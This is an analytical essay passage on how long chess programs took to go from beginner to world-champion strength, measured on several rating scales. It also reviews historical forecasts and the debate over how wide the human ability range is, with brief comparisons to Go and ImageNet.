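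Someone who distrusts the 1957 figure can pick a higher starting point. Arpad Elo's rating bands, reprinted in *Magic numbers* (Keene, 1986), call players below 1200 novices and separate class B from class A amateurs at 1800. The best home program passed 1800 during 1985, rising from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 1827 a year later. It passed Kasparov's 2851 between the end of 2005 and June 2006. Going from a good amateur to the best human therefore took between 20 and 21½ years. This crossing is shorter than AI Impacts', but its start and end are both based on actual results.

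### Home computers and supercomputers

In 1957 a chess program needed one of the few large computers in existence, but 49 years later Rybka ran on an ordinary PC. The best machines in between were supercomputers or had purpose-built chips, and they were much stronger than anything on the Swedish list. The table combines that list with Regan's milestones from *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*.

| Level | Large or special-purpose machines | Home computers |
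|---|---|---|
| Master, 2200 | early 1980s (Belle and Cray Blitz) | 1993 |
| International Master, 2400 | 1988 (Hitech) | 1997 |
| Grandmaster, 2500 | about 1988 (Deep Thought) | 1999 |
| World champion | 1997 (Deep Blue, in a match) | 2006 (Rybka, by rating) |

Home computers were about a decade behind at every level. The real gap may have been smaller at the lower levels, because some of the early ratings were American, and people at the time added about 180 points to convert a Swedish rating to an American one. That is about three years of progress at the Swedish list's usual pace. Thompson (1990), who built Belle, wrote that shops were already selling master-level machines, three years before one appears on the Swedish list.

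The crossing ended in 1997, after about 40 years, if "AI" means the best machine anywhere, and in 2006 if it means a program that anyone could run at home. AI Impacts prefers 2006 because Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ victory over Kasparov doesn't show that it had the higher rating. That is fair, because Deep Blue would have lost the match if one of its wins had gone the other way. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. Regan later rated both sides by the quality of their moves and got 2850 for Deep Blue and 2585 for Kasparov, each with a margin of error of about 200 points or more. So for the best machine, 1997 looks right to within a few years.

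The 2006 date is inexact because the Swedish testers used the same 1200 MHz processor from 2001 to 2007, while the PCs in shops got faster. At the end of 2003, the best program was 60 points below Kasparov. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the usual rule of thumb as 70 points for each doubling of speed, so a PC twice as fast might have closed the gap.

The testers also moved the whole list several times to keep it in line with human ratings. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions between 1985 and 1989, totalling about 180 points, and another of 100 points in 2000, when the top programs' ratings seemed too high. Without that last reduction, the best program of 2002 would have had 2859 points, and the list would have shown a program passing Kasparov four years earlier. Results against people can't settle the date, but they make an earlier one plausible.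 Deep Fritz drew an eight-game match with the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2002, and Deep Junior drew a six-game match with Kasparov in 2003.

Even a single machine could have very different ratings. The Novag Super Constellation led the Swedish list in 1984 with 1631 points but had an official American rating of 2018. Converting between the two systems accounts for less than half of that difference. Opponents also mattered, since people who often played against computers could expect a new one to perform about 100 points below its rating against them.

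### One history on four scales

The next table expresses the 1957 rating and those on the Swedish list in three other ways. Percentiles are relative to the 65,455 players in the US Chess Federation's *USCF Ratings Distribution Charts* (2004), which groups them in 100-point bands. The last two columns use the Elo formula, with the champion's rating fixed at 2851. Figures from 1984 on are for the end of the year.

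| Year | Elo rating | Percentile of US players | Expected score against the champion | Odds against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 800 | 38 | 0.0007% | 1 to 134,000 |
| 1984 | 1631 | 79 | 0.09% | 1 to 1,120 |
| 1985 | 1827 | 89 | 0.3% | 1 to 360 |
| 1990 | 2138 | 97.4 | 1.6% | 1 to 61 |
| 1995 | 2306 | 99.2 | 4% | 1 to 23 |
| 1999 | 2594 | 99.87 | 19% | 1 to 4.4 |
| 2002 | 2759 | 99.99 | 37% | 1 to 1.7 |
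| 2006 | 2902 | 100 | 57% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 2008 | 3238 | 100 | 90% | 9.3 to 1 |

By the end of 1985, 28 of the 49 years had passed. AI had covered half the distance from beginner to champion in Elo points and 82% of it in percentiles. It had covered about 0.5% in expected score and even less in odds.

#### The last percentile

The 99th percentile of those American players is a rating of about 2282. Home computers passed it between the end of 1993 and the end of 1995, and took another 10 to 12½ years to pass Kasparov. The last percentile therefore took a fifth to a quarter of the whole crossing, and about half of the period that the Swedish list covers. If 180 points are added to convert the programs' ratings to American ones, the programs reached the 99th percentile in 1990, and the last percentile took 15 years or more.

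The result also depends on which players are in the comparison. ChessTV's *United States Chess Federation* shows the ratings of a much stronger group, the approximately 5,000 active American players on the international list. The 1985 program would be at about the 60th percentile of this group instead of the 89th. The 99th percentile would be near 2470. Home computers passed that rating in 1999, so the last percentile would have taken six or seven years.

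A group's definition can change too. The federation's charts separate "scholastic" members, mostly schoolchildren, from everyone else. In the US Chess Federation's *2002 Regular Rating Distribution Chart* (2002), a player rated 800 ranks above 10% of non-scholastic members, compared with 29% in the 2004 chart. The federation had probably changed how it sorted people, because the number of non-scholastic members rated below 200 rose from 229 to 2,388, and adults can't have got that much worse at chess in two years.

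#### From 10% to 90%

A program with an expected score of 10% against the champion is rated 382 points lower, and one with an expected score of 90% is rated 382 points higher, so a program must gain about 763 points to go from 10% to 90%. Programs gained 43 points a year on average from 1957 to 2006, and 58 a year on the Swedish list from 1984 to 2006. The crossing takes 18 years at the first rate and 13 at the second.

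On the actual list, the passage took about nine years, from 1999 to 2008, because the top rating jumped by 303 points in 2008. That year the testers bought faster computers, and a strong new version of Rybka came out. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes an estimate by Grace that the hardware was worth about 120 points. If we subtract those points from every rating after the upgrade, programs reach 90% in 2016 instead of 2008, and the passage takes about 17 years.

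#### Floors and ceilings

Most of the crossing barely shows up in either the expected score against the champion or the percentile. The expected score stayed below 1% until 1990, so even a hundred-game match would have taught observers very little about the previous three decades of progress. By then, the percentile was already above 97 and had less than three points left to rise.

People who judged machines by their results against top players saw little but losses, which hid the machines' improvement. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* recounts that in 1973 David Levy, a Scottish International Master who had bet that no program would beat him within ten years, wrote that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. According to Scientific American (1990), a reporter asked Kasparov in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster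 before 2000, and he answered "No way". Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. A rating would have been a better guide, because even a program rated 2300 should score 24% against a grandmaster rated 2500, and so would eventually win if it played enough games.

Kasparov's matches against the best chess machines look like a sudden breakthrough. The machines scored 0 out of 2 points in 1989, 2 out of 6 in 1996, and 3.5 out of 6 in 1997.

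### What each scale forecast in 1985

Suppose someone at the end of 1985 draws a straight line from the 1957 beginner through the latest home computer and extends it to the champion's level. Someone else does the same for the largest machines, which had reached a rating of about 2200 by 1983. Each tries all four scales.

| Scale | Forecast for home computers | Forecast for the largest machines |
|---|---|---|
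| Elo rating | 2013 | 1995 |
| Percentile | 1992 | 1984 |
| Expected score against the champion | the year 7070 | the year 2520 |
| Odds against the champion | the year 12,150 | the year 3060 |
| What happened | 2006 | 1997 |

The Elo forecasts were off by seven and two years. The percentile forecasts were 14 and 13 years too early, and the last two scales gave no useful forecasts. It makes little sense to draw a straight line through odds of 1 to 134,000 and 1 to 360, but on a logarithmic axis the odds give the same dates as Elo.

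These forecasters use information that wasn't available in 1985, including Kasparov's later peak rating of 2851 and percentiles from a 2004 chart. A real forecaster in 1985 would have had to use something like Bobby Fischer's best rating, 2785, in place of Kasparov's. That change moves the home-computer forecast to 2011 and the actual crossing to 2003, so the forecast is off by about as much as before.

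The uncertain figure for 1957 matters more. If that first program actually played at 1200 Elo, the Elo line for home computers reaches the champion's rating in 2031 instead of 2013. For the largest machines, the date moves only from 1995 to 2000, because their ratings were already closer to the champion's.

Elo worked here because chess programs happened to gain rating points at a fairly steady pace. AI Impacts found no jump on the Swedish list worth ten years of earlier progress, and even the 2008 jump was worth only four. But from the end of 2008 to the end of 2023, the top rating rose by 23 points a year, less than half the earlier rate, partly because strong programs draw so often. A forecaster who relied on Elo because it had worked in the human range would have overestimated later ratings.

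#### The forecasts people made

Levy published *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* in 1986. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993) reports that in the same year he extended a graph of programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and estimated that a program would beat the world champion in 1994. His estimate was three years too early. His graph began ten years after Moravec's, so his estimate didn't depend on the doubtful 1957 figure.

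At the 1989 computer world championship in Edmonton, organisers asked 43 computer scientists and strong players the same question. The median answer was about 2000 and the average about 2005, leaving out one person who said "never". Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building Deep Thought and later built Deep Blue, said 1994. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than the date from his earlier graph.

Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz, had predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in 2000. In March 1993, four years before Deep Blue's victory, he changed his estimate to somewhere between 2010 and 2020. He had spent years trying to teach his program when an isolated passed pawn is strong and when it is weak, and he didn't think faster searching would make up for such gaps in its knowledge. He was right about the weakness, but it mattered less than he thought, and simply extending the graph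 of computer ratings gave a better forecast than his.

Extrapolating from past rating gains could also give wrong forecasts. Programs gained rating points with each extra move they looked ahead, and in 1990 Hsu's team projected that Deep Thought's successor would reach 3400. Hans Berliner's group, which had built Hitech, warned that such projections had repeatedly overestimated the real gain. They concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Regan notes that Deep Blue ended up between the two forecasts.

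### How wide is the human range?

These dates are relevant to a broader argument about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that people exaggerate the gap in intelligence between an ordinary person and a genius, which he considers tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. If so, an AI that took decades to get from the level of a mouse to that of an ordinary human might need very little time to reach Einstein's.

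Grace answered that, historically, AI took decades to cross the human range in chess and Go, and about two decades in backgammon. AI Impacts (2020) adds more than 30 years for draughts and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where the upper reference point is a strong professional. The Go figure is uncertain for the same reason as the chess one, which is that early programs didn't play in human tournaments and their ratings are guesses by people who knew the programs.

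Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, found both sides convincing and tried to reconcile them. Harmful mutations might make people vary more than expected, as Grace suggested. Brains might be so badly suited to chess that small differences in how people use them have large effects. AI might be far ahead of people in some parts of a skill and far behind in others, so that its average stays within the human range for a long time. Or humans might be so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large.

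To illustrate that last idea, he made up a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The average person is 90 points above the mouse, and Einstein is 100 points above the average person. An AI that gains ten points a year takes nine years to get from mouse to average person and ten more to reach Einstein, which is Grace's pattern. If the AI's score on the same scale instead doubles every ten years, it takes 33 years to get from mouse to average person and only ten more to reach Einstein, which is closer to Yudkowsky's pattern.

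The time a crossing takes equals the width of the range divided by the average speed. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the range, which was 2,051 Elo points at about 42 a year, or 62 percentile points at about 1.3 a year. Changing the scale changes the width and the speed together, so we can't tell from the duration alone whether the range was wide or progress was slow.

Grace's record therefore counts strongly against any general rule that AI passes quickly through the human range. It doesn't show that the range is wide or that the next crossing will be slow, because speed also depends on how fast computers improve and how much effort people put in. A sudden rise in investment, for example, may explain much of Go's quick finish. Yudkowsky's claim that the range is "tiny" needs a scale, and even if the range is tiny on that scale, slow progress would take a long time to cross it.

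Grace gave a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. She estimated very roughly, from the loose correlation between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a human brain's size would add 300 points. An AI that improved at that rate would need about seven doublings to get from beginner to champion, while the chess programs would have needed between 34 and 68.

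*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, played against copies of itself that had half as much time. Its rating was about 1900 with very little computing and about 2800 with sixteen times as much. Programs on the Swedish list took from about 1986 to 2004 to make the same climb. The ratings at the low end are rough, and come from adding up gaps between versions of one program, but sixteen times is still a surprisingly small increase in computing for most of the distance from good amateur to champion. At the top of the experiment's range, a further doubling added only 14 points.

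### Talent, training and ImageNet

A reader commenting on Grace's article raises a different objection. The worst chess players have hardly practised, while the best have trained intensively since childhood. If most of the gap between them comes from training, we can learn little from chess about the gap between an ordinary mind and Einstein's. A fair comparison would use people of different ability who had all practised equally, or not at all.

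Much of the human range seems to come from differences in training rather than talent. In the 2002 American chart, scholastic members had an average rating of 608 and other members 1429. Children differ from adults in more than practice, but talent isn't a plausible explanation for that 821-point gap. In Go, one informal guess is that if everyone trained extensively, about ten handicap stones would separate an unusually weak person from the best in the world, instead of the usual thirty or more. The wider range may still be the right one for some questions. Someone who wants to know when AI will replace trained professionals, for example, has to include the effects of training.

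On ImageNet, a photograph-sorting test, AI went from the untrained human level to the trained one between 2012 and 2015, compared with decades in chess and Go. The ImageNet levels, however, are very different from a chess beginner and Kasparov. The untrained level is the median of five people, mostly friends of the AI Impacts researchers, who got between 11% and 26% of the photographs wrong. The trained level is the score of the better of two researchers, who got 5.1% wrong after practising on 500 photographs. The other got 12% wrong after practising on 100. As AI Impacts acknowledges, ImageNet has no human expert comparable to Kasparov, because nobody has trained for it since childhood.

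Because there are so few people in the comparison, the dates could easily shift. In 2010 the best program had an error rate of 28.2%, worse than all five people. The winning program of 2012 had an error rate of 15.3%, better than the median of the five but worse than the best. AI therefore took five years, instead of three, to go from below the weakest untrained person to above the trained one.

A later study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, had stronger human competition. Its five participants trained and labelled photographs over the course of a year, and only models from 2020 matched the best of them. With that person as the upper reference point, the crossing took eight years. The study also allowed for photographs with more than one correct label, so better-trained people don't account for all of the extra five years. On a newer set of photographs, the people did as well as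 before and every model did worse.
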